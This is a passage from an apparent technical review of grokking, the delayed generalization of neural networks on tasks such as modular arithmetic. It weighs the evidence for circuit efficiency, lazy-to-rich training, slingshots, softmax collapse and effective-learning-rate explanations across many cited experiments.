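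Barron's team proposes that spikes help only in networks with layer normalization before the output and no weight decay. If a spike enlarges the weights before that layer, each later step is smaller relative to those weights. This acts like lowering the learning rate, which often helps late in training. They report no experiment testing this. The proposal also may not explain the staircase on modular division, since Liu and colleagues say they switched layer normalization off in their main arithmetic experiments.

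Thilak and colleagues had already found a way to get generalization without spikes. They rescaled the features and the last layer's weights to length 1 and divided the resulting logits by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.25, the transformer on division trained stably without weight decay, and its test accuracy still rose late. On subtraction, some instability returned near the end of training. They conclude that keeping the norms from growing without limit may matter most, and that slingshots are an inefficient way to do it.

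The late rise in test accuracy on division is the best evidence against the claim that grokking without regularization requires slingshots, but it came from training that rescaled the weights, which is itself a strong constraint. None of these studies repeated the original division run with exact gradients as the only change.

### Where slingshots could matter

Slingshots can't be the general cause of grokking. Gromov's network grokked with plain gradient descent and squared-error loss. Many of the one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay grokked without any slingshots. In Thilak and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay eliminated both the slingshots and the delay before generalization.

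The original claim covers only training without explicit regularization, so these cases don't contradict it. In practice it also covers only cross-entropy and adaptive optimizers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that slingshots replace regularization in this setting by favoring the simpler, generalizing solution. Prieto and colleagues suggest instead that a slingshot helps by moving the network out of full softmax collapse, so it can learn again. If they are right, the spike counteracts the effects of rounding errors, and a network with exact gradients would not need it.

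Slingshots could still explain the timing in this narrower setting. Margin growth alone is too slow to explain it, so something else must speed up generalization. Thilak's team found that in runs on addition, multiplication and division, the layers before the classifier moved farther from their initial values when slingshots occurred than when a large $\epsilon$ prevented them. This would be expected if spikes helped the network learn new features, but the large $\epsilon$ also shortened every small-gradient step, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the spikes from the effect of step size.

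## The evidence for competing circuits, tested against the rival explanations

Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from the theory of circuit efficiency and then tested them. They know of no other explanation of grokking that has made such surprising predictions in advance and had them confirmed. But a confirmed prediction favors competing circuits only if the rival explanations predict something else. Few of the experiments compared the explanations directly, so the rivals' predictions usually have to be inferred from their assumptions rather than taken from published results.

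### Norm and dataset size in separate networks

If memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, a network that only memorizes should need a larger weight norm to produce the same logits, while a network that only generalizes should not. Varma's team produced purely memorizing networks by training one-layer transformers on random labels, which follow no rule. They produced generalizing ones by training on large parts of the table for addition modulo 113, and checked that more than 95% of the norm of the logits came from the trigonometric circuit. They varied the dataset size, the random initialization and the weight decay, and recorded each network's final weight norm and its logit for the correct answer.

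Both predictions held on average. For a given logit, the norm rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. Random initialization also had a large effect, especially on memorization, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones.

Random labels may overstate how much memorizing real addition requires. The addition table is symmetric, and Varma and colleagues note that one way to memorize it is to give $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ the same answer. Random labels rule this out. With 30% of the table in training, about 30% of the training pairs have their mirror image in the training set, so storing one answer for both would save roughly 15% of the entries, which is too little to change the trend.

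The trend doesn't require competing circuits, though. The theory's argument that an extra training example can't lower the required norm applies to any procedure that looks for the smallest-norm fit, and it holds exactly for kernel methods. A supporter of the lazy-to-rich explanation would therefore expect the same trend, and so would a supporter of *Omnigrok*, which attributes a larger norm to unstructured representations. The softmax collapse and slingshot explanations make no prediction about this trend.

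The measurement confirms an assumption of the theory, but it can't show that the two circuits ever coexist in one network, because each network tested contained only one of them.

### Ungrokking

In the ungrokking experiment, Varma's team trained a network on the full table for addition modulo 113 and then continued training on a small subset. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, or 3% to 12% of the table, with ten random starts for each size. On small enough subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. At an intermediate size, test accuracy settled at a middling value.

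The team plotted final test accuracy against subset size. Accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, including permutations, and most showed a transition that did not depend on weight decay.

The first stage trained the network on the full table, including every pair later used for testing, so its high accuracy at the start of the second stage is not by itself evidence of generalization. But networks trained on that much data rely almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit, so stored answers probably contributed little to that accuracy.

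The lazy-to-rich explanation does not predict this collapse. It attributes poor generalization to features that the network has not yet changed, but a grokked network already has good features. The grokked network also fits the subset from the start, so the gradient of its training loss is close to zero. Lazy training would leave it unchanged, so something else must move it away from the rule.

Softmax collapse doesn't obviously supply that push. Rounding errors lowered test accuracy in the Barron team's two-layer networks, but they don't explain why there would be a threshold in subset size. Slingshots are also an unlikely cause, since Varma and colleagues saw none in most of their experiments. A fixed norm threshold is no better an explanation. Below the critical dataset size, memorizing takes less norm than the rule, so the network should forget the rule as its norm falls. *Omnigrok*,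 however, associates a falling norm with better generalization.

A preference for small norms alone predicts most of the result. The earlier two-parameter model, $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ with $x_1+x_2$ as the correct answer, shows why. If it is trained with weak weight decay on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labeled 1, both parameters end close to 1, and the model is nearly right on every input. If the experimenter then removes (0, 1), weight decay shrinks $\theta_2$ to zero, and stronger decay only makes this happen sooner. The model still fits (1, 0) but gets (0, 1) wrong.

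This model loses part of the rule without seeing any new examples, even though it has no memorizing mechanism to take over, and the outcome doesn't depend on the strength of the decay. It lacks the threshold, however, because a larger linear model would lose accuracy gradually as examples were removed. A threshold would appear if the task had two separate families of solutions whose smallest norms crossed at some dataset size. That explanation is close to the argument of Varma's team, but it doesn't require both solutions to be present in the weights at once.

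The independence from weight decay seems to conflict with *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which studies addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. It reports a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1, below which networks fail to generalize however long they train. But it counts a run as a failure if the network has not generalized within 150,000 steps, so it can't support the claim about unlimited training. In its fitted law, the time to generalize is proportional to $\lambda^{-0.64}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Lowering the decay from 1 to 0.1 would therefore lengthen a run of 40,000 steps to about 175,000, which would count as a failure. The boundary may only mark where runs exceed the time limit.

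### Semi-grokking and the second critical size

Semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy, was harder to produce. Varma's team trained ten networks from different random starts at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size because networks close to it take an extremely long time to generalize. They relied on chance to make the two circuits evenly matched in some runs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking, and one of them reached 83% test accuracy.

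Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the weight norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. The team guesses that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more training. The six clear cases may therefore be unfinished runs rather than stable mixtures.

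They explain the plateaus by proposing that the network finds a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. This fits the drop in norm, but it weakens the theory's assumption that nothing lies between memorization and the general rule. Gradual feature learning could also produce plateaus. The trigonometric circuit adds up several frequencies, and a network that had learned only some of them might get some pairs right and others wrong.

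Rounding errors may have contributed too. In the 83% run, test accuracy spiked several times and the training loss fluctuated, which the team could not explain. Barron's team saw loss spikes in a similar transformer with the same weight decay of 1, and an exact softmax removed them. Repeating the semi-grokking runs with that softmax would show whether the spikes have the same cause.

Comparing the two experiments is more informative. A network trained from a random start needed about 2,000 pairs to reach a test accuracy of about 70%, while networks that had already grokked kept the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If relative efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept".

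They also report that, for every ungrokking run, the grokked network ended with a lower training loss than a network trained from a random start. Training from scratch had therefore missed a better solution. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, memorization probably persists because the network takes very long to find the rule, not because weight decay favors memorization. The lazy-to-rich explanation is an attempt to account for this slowness, which the theory of circuit efficiency assumes.

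After ungrokking, the team also compared the part of the correct logit that came from the trigonometric circuit with the part that didn't. The ratio rose by six orders of magnitude while the dataset grew less than fourfold, which is a suspiciously large change. In the theory's formula for mixtures, the ratio depends on the parameter norm needed to memorize relative to the norm needed to generalize. With the exponent $\kappa=1.2$ from the simulation, the ratio grows as the cube of this relative norm, which would have to rise a hundredfold to produce a millionfold change. With $\kappa=1.8$, the ratio grows as the 18th power, so the relative norm would only have to rise by a factor of 2.2. Either the exponent is close to 2 or the measured ratio exaggerates the change.

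The second possibility is probably at least part of the answer, because Varma and colleagues warn that their measure is flawed. Both circuits give high logits to the correct answers on training pairs, so the trigonometric part picks up some of the memorizing circuit's output. The measure therefore overstates generalization and understates memorization. In some semi-grokking networks, the memorizing part even had large negative values for correct answers.

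### Two mechanisms in one transformer

To find out whether both mechanisms exist in the same network, Nanda and colleagues tracked two measures through training. Their trained transformer relied on five frequencies. For the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the parts of the logits that follow the sum $a+b$ at those frequencies. For the excluded loss, they removed only the five frequencies and measured how well the rest fitted the training data. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them.

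| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period, the trigonometric part of the logits improved while the rest fitted the training data less and less well. Training loss stayed flat, so the trigonometric part was apparently taking over from the rest. The weight norm fell gradually in this period and sharply in the next, when test loss dropped. Nanda's team concludes that weight decay removed the memorized solution once the general one was in place.

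These curves count against a sudden switch from lazy to rich training, because the trigonometric part began to form about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. They are weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by looking at the finished network, so a single mechanism that slowly became more periodic would also have lowered the restricted loss and raised the excluded loss.

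The curves also can't show that the trigonometric part displaced the memorized part, since weight decay might have weakened the memorized part even if the trigonometric part had not grown. The excluded loss leveled off just when test loss dropped. Perhaps the memorized part was already of little use on the training data by then, and the final stage removed what was left of it, which mattered only on unseen pairs.

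Varma's team tracked their own two measures in a randomly chosen run. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200. From then until about step 1,500, the correct logits from both parts rose while the weight norm fell. The memorizing part kept getting stronger while the generalizing part formed, which isn't what one would expect if the generalizing part simply displaced it. By step 1,500 the trigonometric logit exceeded the memorizing logit, but test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. By step 4,000 the memorizing logit was close to zero. The order of events fits the theory, although the measure's bias toward the trigonometric part makes it uncertain when the trigonometric logit overtook the memorizing one.

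One could test displacement by subtracting the trigonometric part of the logits, at all frequencies, before computing the loss, so that building the trigonometric circuit would not lower the loss. If the memorizing part then kept its strength under weight decay, its decline in ordinary runs would be due to the trigonometric circuit's growth. If it declined anyway, weight decay would be enough to explain the decline.

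### Separate neurons for rules and exceptions

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for separate mechanisms among a network's neurons. When a network grokked on sparse parity, a small group of neurons grew quickly in norm and came to dominate the predictions, while the rest slowly decayed. Merrill and colleagues interpret this as competition between a dense subnetwork that generalizes poorly and a sparse one that generalizes well.

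One group of neurons grew while the other shrank, so a network's total norm can hide changes within it. This doesn't show that the first group's growth caused the second to shrink. If training includes weight decay, neurons that contribute little shrink at a steady rate whether or not others grow. A rich-training account would also predict that the neurons that respond to the relevant bits grow fastest, because feature learning reinforces itself.

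Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, provide stronger evidence for coexistence. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition with squared-error loss and replaced a share of the training labels with random ones. The random labels follow no rule, so the network can fit them only by memorizing them. In the main experiments, they trained on half of the addition table and corrupted 35% of the labels in that half.

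Without regularization, the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the corrupted training set and the test set. To find out which neurons did what, Doshi's team measured how periodic each neuron's weights were. They split a neuron's weights into frequency components $\tilde u_j$ and computed the inverse participation ratio

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_j|\tilde u_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j|\tilde u_j|^2\right)^2}.$$

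It equals 1 if a single component carries all the weight and $1/p$ if the weight is spread evenly over $p$ components. For addition modulo 97, its lowest value is about 0.01.

The neurons fell into two groups, one with high values and one with low values. When the team removed neurons starting with the lowest values, accuracy on the corrupted examples dropped while test accuracy stayed high. When they started with the highest, test accuracy dropped but the network still reproduced the corrupted labels. Each group could therefore work without the other. This test is much more direct than splitting up the logits because it damaged each mechanism separately.

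Without regularization, the same networks generalized almost perfectly while keeping their memorizing neurons, so generalization does not require displacing them. With enough weight decay, training had two stages. The network first grokked, with high accuracy on both training and test data. Its training accuracy then fell suddenly from 100% to about 65%, as it stopped reproducing the corrupted labels and gave the true answers instead. The memorizing neurons disappeared after the network had generalized, so their removal can't have caused the rise in test accuracy.

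In the original puzzle, the data were clean, so a generalizing circuit could replace the memorizing one without raising the training loss. These networks were trained on corrupted labels, which a generalizing circuit does not reproduce, so removing the memorized answers makes the fit worse. This probably explains why the strength of weight decay affected their final state, whereas it cancels out in the theory of circuit efficiency.

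Doshi and colleagues also describe weight decay as turning memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Dropout had a similar effect. Batch normalization left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence on the output. If weight decay does convert neurons this way, it would be wrong to picture two fixed circuits, one growing and the other shrinking, as in the simulation by Varma's team.

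### Generalizing from less data with a teacher

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report grokking below the critical dataset size. They trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the pairs for addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it as the teacher for a student network that learned addition modulo 107. In this method, called knowledge distillation, the student learns to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers.

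The student failed to generalize within 30,000 iterations when trained on 20% of the pairs without a teacher. With a teacher, it generalized quickly, even without weight decay, and its weight norm rose. Weight decay still improved its final accuracy. All these runs used StableMax, so softmax collapse is unlikely to explain the difference.

This would contradict the theory if the critical size meant the point where the two circuits are equally efficient, but Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi use the term for the amount of data below which they saw no generalization, about 25% of the table. Their 20% is about 2,290 pairs, which is more than Varma's team used in the semi-grokking runs, and many of those runs generalized after millions of epochs. Power and colleagues found that smaller datasets need more training, so the students without a teacher may not have trained for long enough.

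The teacher also changes the task, because its probabilities give the student information that the training labels don't contain. Matching them may make memorizing much harder for the student, or it may teach the student useful features directly. Either way, the result doesn't distinguish circuit competition from slow feature learning. It is, however, another example of a network that generalizes without weight decay while its norm rises.

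### Model size and the speed of memorization

The theory of circuit efficiency assumes how fast each of the two circuits forms. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye measured each speed separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the pairs for modular division. The memorization time was the number of epochs a model took to fit the same number of examples with random labels. The generalization time was the number of epochs a model took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs from the real task.

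A model can be large enough to memorize its training set and still not grok. Song and Ye estimated that their models could store 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, the 6,328 training labels contain about 43,300 bits, so a model with about 55,000 parameters should be able to store them. Yet models larger than this still generalized without a delay, learning the rule instead of memorizing the data first.

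Both times fall as models grow, and the memorization time falls faster. Formulas that Song and Ye fitted to their measurements give these approximate values:

| Modulus | Parameters | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 | 200,000 | 210 | 120 |
| 113 | 500,000 | 16 | 45 |
| 199 | 500,000 | 1,100 | 35 |

For modulus 113, the smaller model should generalize at once, and the larger one should grok. For modulus 199, the training set is about three times as large, and memorizing it takes so long that the delay before generalization should disappear again.

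Across ten moduli, the model size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking began, though the actual sizes were about 32% smaller than predicted. The formulas also implied that no model would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193). In the test runs, a few cases still appeared at moduli 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

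This supports one of the theory's three conditions, that memorizing is faster than generalizing when a network groks. Song and Ye don't test whether either process weakens the other, which they leave to later work. Their generalization time comes from runs in which the network may also have been memorizing.

The crossing also fits an explanation in which the readout adapts faster than the features, since that would involve two speeds as well. The lazy-to-rich explanation makes a more specific prediction, that a larger initialization should move the point where grokking begins. The experiments on initialization scale were inconclusive because the researchers could determine both the crossing and the start of grokking in only five comparisons.

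### A rule lost during language-model training

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) describes a small language model that learned a rule and then lost it in the same training run. The model had 11.5 million parameters and was trained on web text. After a prompt such as "Sue cried because", it should prefer "she" to "he". In one run it did so on 94% of new prompts by step 925, but on almost none by step 3,500. It still answered correctly after male names. The examples supporting the rule had stayed in the training data.

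They attribute the loss to displacement by the more common word "he". As evidence, they measured how much more probable the model made "she" than "he" after female names. In the two runs where this measure was reliable, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy. This is a weak test because accuracy also depends on which of the two words is more probable, so the two measures should change together whatever the cause, even though they use different prompts.

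In models that kept the rule, a single attention head in the last layer carried 75–90% of the preference for "she". No such head dominated in the models that lost it, and information about the name's gender faded from the internal representation. The rule therefore did not stay intact inside the network, as it would if a simple competition between logits had only overridden it at the output.

When Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in a corpus of children's stories, the model lost the rule in proportion to how many cases they changed. But adding supporting sentences to the web text did not bring the rule back, even at three times the density that sustained it in the stories. Twelve of their 42 preregistered predictions failed, and another eight could not be scored.

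As in the ungrokking experiments, the network's history affects what it retains. But the common word "he" is a statistical pattern, not a store of training answers, and it conflicts with the rule on the training data. Li and Sreedhar also did not compare the norms the pattern and the rule need. Their experiment supports competition between patterns in a broad sense but does little to explain why a network generalizes long after fitting its data.

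### A delay without the expected circuit

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to combine two stored facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. In this example, the expected circuit first recovers the spouse in the middle layers and then looks up the birthplace. The team checked for this circuit by decoding the middle layers.

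Some facts were never combined with others in the training questions. In an ordinary run, the model fitted its training data by about step 100,000, began to recover the intermediate person over the next 200,000 steps, and answered unseen combinations reliably only after a million steps. This looks like the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues found in arithmetic.

By changing the training questions, He's team showed that the delay and the circuit can occur separately. When they added questions that used the neglected facts in both positions, the circuit formed within 300,000 steps, without the long delay. When they used those facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, but the model did not recover the intermediate person, a result they call fake grokking. These models later learned new facts but failed to combine them with old ones, which supports the view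 that they worked differently.

The finding doesn't refute circuit competition, because a different generalizing mechanism could have displaced memorization in the fake-grokking models, and the decoding method could have missed an intermediate step represented in an unusual form. It also covers only one task and one kind of transformer. But it means a learning curve can't count as evidence for a particular circuit, even in a model known to form that circuit under other conditions.

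### Which findings separate the explanations

The ranking below starts with the findings that are hardest to explain without distinct memorizing and generalizing solutions. It is a judgment based on the inferences above, because no experiment has tested all the explanations on the same networks.

| Rank | Finding | Counts against | Alternative that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ungrokking at a threshold that doesn't depend on weight decay | A lazy start, softmax collapse, slingshots and a fixed norm threshold as full explanations | A preference for small norms among distinct solutions |
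| 2 | Separate neurons for the rule and for corrupted labels | A single mechanism that serves both purposes | Coexistence without displacement |
| 3 | Opposite trends in restricted and excluded loss | A sudden switch from lazy to rich training | One mechanism that gradually becomes periodic |
| 4 | Semi-grokking | A single jump from memorization to the full rule | Features learned in stages, or unfinished training |
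| 5 | Sparse neurons that grow while others decay | Total weight norm as an adequate description | Selective feature learning with weight decay |
| 6 | The crossing of memorization and generalization times | The idea that enough capacity to memorize is sufficient for grokking | Any explanation with a fast and a slow process |
| 7 | Rising norm for memorization in separate networks | None of the rivals | Any preference for small norms |
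| 8 | Distillation with little data | The need for weight decay or a falling norm | Slow feature learning, or a change in the task |

Ungrokking ranks above the corrupted-label experiment as evidence for competing circuits because it uses clean data and rules out more of the rival explanations. The corrupted-label experiment ranks higher on the narrower question of whether two mechanisms can exist in one network. The ranking omits the language-model and fact-combination experiments because they test related claims on tasks where the rival explanations make no clear prediction.

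## Whether the explanations describe one process

Several teams have tried to restate a rival explanation in their own terms. Where this works, the two explanations may describe the same process. Kumar and colleagues make the most explicit attempt, going through the three conditions in the theory of circuit efficiency one at a time.

### Circuits translated into training regimes

Kumar's team accepts that there are two kinds of solution. They identify the memorizing circuit with what the network learns in lazy training, and the generalizing circuit with what it learns in rich training. They also accept that the memorizing circuit is stronger early on, which in their terms means the network starts out lazy. They reject the remaining condition, that the generalizing circuit is more efficient, because the weight norm of their networks rose during grokking.

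The theory of circuit efficiency assumes that the generalizing circuit is slower to learn, which is a weak point. The translation helps by suggesting why it might be slower. If the initial features suit the task badly, the network can still use them to fit its training data long before it finds better ones.

But "lazy" and "rich" describe how the whole network trains, so a network can't be in both regimes at once. Circuits are parts of a network, and two of them can contribute to its logits at the same time. In the networks trained on corrupted labels, for example, one group of neurons stored answers while another followed the rule.

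Lazy training also isn't the same as memorizing. A lazy network generalizes well if the labels match its initial kernel, and a network can change its features a great deal without generalizing. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, report such a case. They trained a fully connected network on arithmetic modulo 41. Its final representation shrank onto a few directions, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. All four combinations therefore occur:

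| | Poor on unseen data | Good on unseen data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features barely change | Early training on the quadratic task | Labels taken from the initial kernel's top eigenvector |
| Features change a lot | The fully connected network modulo 41 | A network that has grokked |

The case against efficiency is weaker than it looks. Efficiency concerns the norms that two solutions need to reach the same training loss, but Kumar's team compared one network at two times with different training losses. On addition modulo 23, the loss was still about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%, and it later fell toward zero. Memorizing the pairs down to that lower loss might have required an even larger norm. Training the same network on random labels until it reaches the same final loss would test this.

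An earlier formulation avoids this dispute. According to Varma and colleagues, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) proposed in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that the generalizing solution is slow to learn but favored by the biases of training, without specifying what those biases are. Varma's team specified the bias as efficiency. Kumar's team also says this earlier work agrees with their argument, so the two sides agree on more than their dispute about norms suggests.

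### Replacing weight decay where there is none

Varma and colleagues guess that implicit regularization by gradient descent adds to the effect of weight decay. The simplest version of this idea is

$$\frac{1}{T}=a\lambda+b,$$

where $T$ is the wait between fitting and generalizing, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $b$ is the contribution of implicit regularization. Suppose a network waits 10,000 steps with a decay of 1 and a million steps with none. The formula then predicts about 92,000 steps at a decay of 0.1 and 500,000 at 0.01. Under weak decay, the wait grows less than in inverse proportion, as it did in the *Omnigrok* runs on handwritten digits.

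A good fit to this formula would be weak evidence, since $b$ could stand for any process that doesn't depend on weight decay. Ungrokking allows a more specific test. In the theory, the critical dataset size is the same at every strength of decay. If implicit regularization favors the same solutions as weight decay, a grokked network that continues training on a small subset without any decay should also lose the rule, only more slowly, and at about the same subset size. The test needs cross-entropy loss computed with an exact softmax. With squared error, a network that fits the subset has almost no gradient, and with an ordinary softmax, rounding errors could stop or disrupt training. If the network kept the rule, the result would be hard to interpret, because without decay the margin can grow too slowly for the change to appear in a run of practical length.

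Varma's team also accepts that a large initial norm can slow learning on tasks such as image classification. If that is its only effect, enlarging the initial weights should delay generalization but leave the critical dataset size unchanged. This prediction depends on training long enough that the starting weights no longer affect the result, and the ungrokking experiments give reason to doubt that this happens.

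### The effective learning rate

A large weight norm can also slow learning by making each update small relative to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to connect the norm, feature learning and the delay in generalization.

Take a network whose output doesn't change when all its weights are multiplied by the same number, as normalization layers can ensure. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, because it now takes twice as large a step to change the output by the same amount. Under gradient descent, the update is half as large and the weights are twice as large, so the relative change falls to a quarter. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so with Adam it falls only to a half. The effective learning rate is therefore

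$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\ \text{ for gradient descent,}\qquad \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\ \text{ for Adam and similar optimizers.}$$

Weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective learning rate, so the norm affects the delay even if the generalizing solution has no particular norm. The effective learning rate measures how far the weights move per step, while laziness depends on how far they have to move, relative to their size, to fit the data. A network can therefore learn slowly without being lazy.

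Lyle's team trained transformers with one attention block on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117, for a million steps. Almost all the networks fitted their training data within about 1,000 steps. The team varied the learning rate and weight decay, and either let the weights' norm change freely or periodically rescaled the weights to their initial norm. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently, while the others needed strong weight decay to do so. Among the networks that weren't rescaled, the learning rate had a larger effect than weight decay.

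Adding layer normalization reversed the result, and the rescaled networks did not generalize at all. Lyle and colleagues explain that layer normalization enlarged the inputs to the attention layer, so each position attended almost entirely to a few others, and further training does not easily undo this. A network can recover by shrinking the weights that compute attention, but rescaling prevents that. When the team applied weight decay to the scale parameters of the normalization layers, the rescaled networks generalized again.

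The team then tested whether raising the learning rate could end the delay. They trained this last kind of network at a rate too low for grokking, for several hundred thousand steps in some runs, then raised the rate and gradually lowered it again. With a peak of 0.01, the pattern of active hidden units changed substantially and the network generalized. With a peak of 0.001, neither happened. Because the intervention came long after the network had fitted its data, it is better evidence about the delay than a constraint imposed from the first step. But the result doesn't favor feature learning over circuit competition, because a higher learning rate would also speed up a slow generalizing circuit.

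The effective learning rate can't explain the longer wait in the clamping study's two-layer networks. Raising their norm by 15% lowers the effective learning rate by about 13%, yet it multiplied the wait by at least as much as an eightfold cut in the learning rate did. Those networks had no normalization layers, so a larger norm also enlarged their logits, which accounted for most of the extra time. The same confound affects the first experiment by Lyle's team, because rescaling a transformer without layer normalization also limits its logits.

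Lyle and colleagues expect the same process to help networks replace features learned from earlier data. They trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for 70 more. When the norm was fixed and the learning rate was raised a second time, final accuracy no longer depended on the size of the first dataset. Networks with a free norm changed their features less in the second stage, although their updates were about as large in absolute terms. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, where an agent's training data change as it improves, repeatedly raising the learning rate helped in some games and destabilized training in others. Stopping the increases early and keeping the rate low gave more consistent gains.

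These experiments support a link between relative update size and feature change. They are weaker evidence about grokking, because they did not require the classifiers to fit their training data well before generalizing.

### A readout and an encoder at different speeds

Chou and colleagues attribute the delay to a readout that adapts faster than the encoder. Their evidence that the readout is biased toward the training data comes from the kernel of the last layer. For $n$ examples, let $K_{ij}=\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the encoder's output for the input $x$, and let $Y$ be the matrix of correct answers. If one froze the encoder and trained a new readout from zero with squared error, the loss would initially fall at the rate

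$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(YKY^\top\right).$$

This rate is high when examples with the same answer have similar features. Chou's team shows that, under a few further assumptions, their alignment measure is a normalized version of this rate.

However, neither $K$ nor $Y$ contains the readout's weights, so the higher alignment on training examples means that the encoder organized those examples by answer better than it did new ones. At least part of the memorization therefore seems to happen in the encoder, which could contain both a memorizing and a generalizing mechanism.

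The comparison networks that didn't grok also differed in several ways. For the fully connected network on modular addition, Chou's team lowered the output scale from 1 to 0.005, raised the effective step size twentyfold, and increased the training share from 50% to 60%. Any of these changes could have reduced the gap in alignment. (Their appendix calls a large output scale "rich" and a small one "lazy", the reverse of Kumar's usage, although both teams find that a larger scale tends to produce grokking.)

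In image classifiers trained by Lyle's team, dividing the readout's learning rate by 10 had no noticeable effect as long as the earlier layers kept theirs. If the relative speed of the readout and the earlier layers controls generalization, slowing the readout should have helped. The experiment used a growing dataset rather than a grokking task, so it would be worth repeating on modular addition.

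Chou and colleagues apply the same split to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again during training while the training loss keeps dropping. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with up to 20% of the labels corrupted. While test accuracy declined, the features became harder to separate by class. A new linear classifier fitted to those features with clean labels still did better than the network, so the network's readout used them poorly. During the recovery, the features matched the corrupted training labels better than the true ones. Without label noise, test accuracy did not decline and these patterns in the features and readout did not appear.

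Grokking and double descent can fit the same description but have different causes. In the double descent run, the features got worse before test accuracy recovered, while in the arithmetic tasks they improved throughout the delay before test accuracy rose.

### Four questions about one delay

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the explanations answer different questions.

| Explanation | Why fitting comes first | Why the later solution wins | What sets the wait | What can block the change |
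| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit efficiency | Memorizing is faster (assumed) | It needs less norm for the same logits | Learning speed of the generalizing circuit; weight decay | Too little data |
| Lazy to rich training | The initial features are enough to fit the data | It removes the training error left by the first fit | Output scale; how well the initial kernel suits the task | Too little data; training that stays lazy |
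| Effective learning rate | No answer | No answer | Update size relative to weight size | Updates that are too small |
| Readout and encoder | The readout adapts faster | Better features support it | Speed of the encoder | Features that get worse |
| Logit growth | No answer | No answer | Time spent scaling up the logits | Softmax collapse |

Several of these explanations could apply to the same network. It might first fit its training data with its initial features, then move to the general rule because weight decay favors a smaller norm. That move might be slow because the updates are small relative to the weights, and it might never finish if rounding errors remove the gradient. Slingshots could matter only in that last case, by restarting learning.

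Stronger weight decay shortens the delay before generalization, but this doesn't establish the mechanism. Weight decay could favor efficient circuits, raise the effective learning rate or limit the logits. Faster learning also doesn't guarantee a better solution, as the failure of the rescaled transformers with layer normalization shows.

### Where the explanations contradict each other

The explanations conflict most clearly over the norm. *Omnigrok* attributes grokking to a norm that starts too large, and the norm-separation delay law requires the norm to be larger just after fitting than after generalizing. The networks of Kumar's team contradict both. The spectral entropy study, which cites the paper on the delay law as a companion, may provide another exception. Its one-layer transformer, trained on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1, fitted its data within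 about 500 steps. The norm rose and then leveled off before the network generalized, which took 14,360 steps on average. Unless the norm later dropped below its value at step 500, this result contradicts the law in the kind of network the law was meant to describe.

These cases don't contradict the claim about efficiency, because that claim concerns the norm needed to reach a given loss. A network trained without weight decay may have a large norm left over from initialization that contributes nothing to its answers.

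The disagreement about whether features change between fitting the training data and generalizing is easier to settle, because measurements show gradual change. Feature learning and the gradual formation of a generalizing circuit may therefore be the same events measured in different ways.

The disagreement over reversal is harder to remove, because circuit efficiency predicts ungrokking and the shift from lazy to rich training does not.

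### What a causal test would need

Truong and colleagues caution that, to their knowledge, no proposed mechanism for grokking, including their own, has passed a fully causal test. Such a test would vary the proposed cause at random while controlling every other relevant quantity in training.

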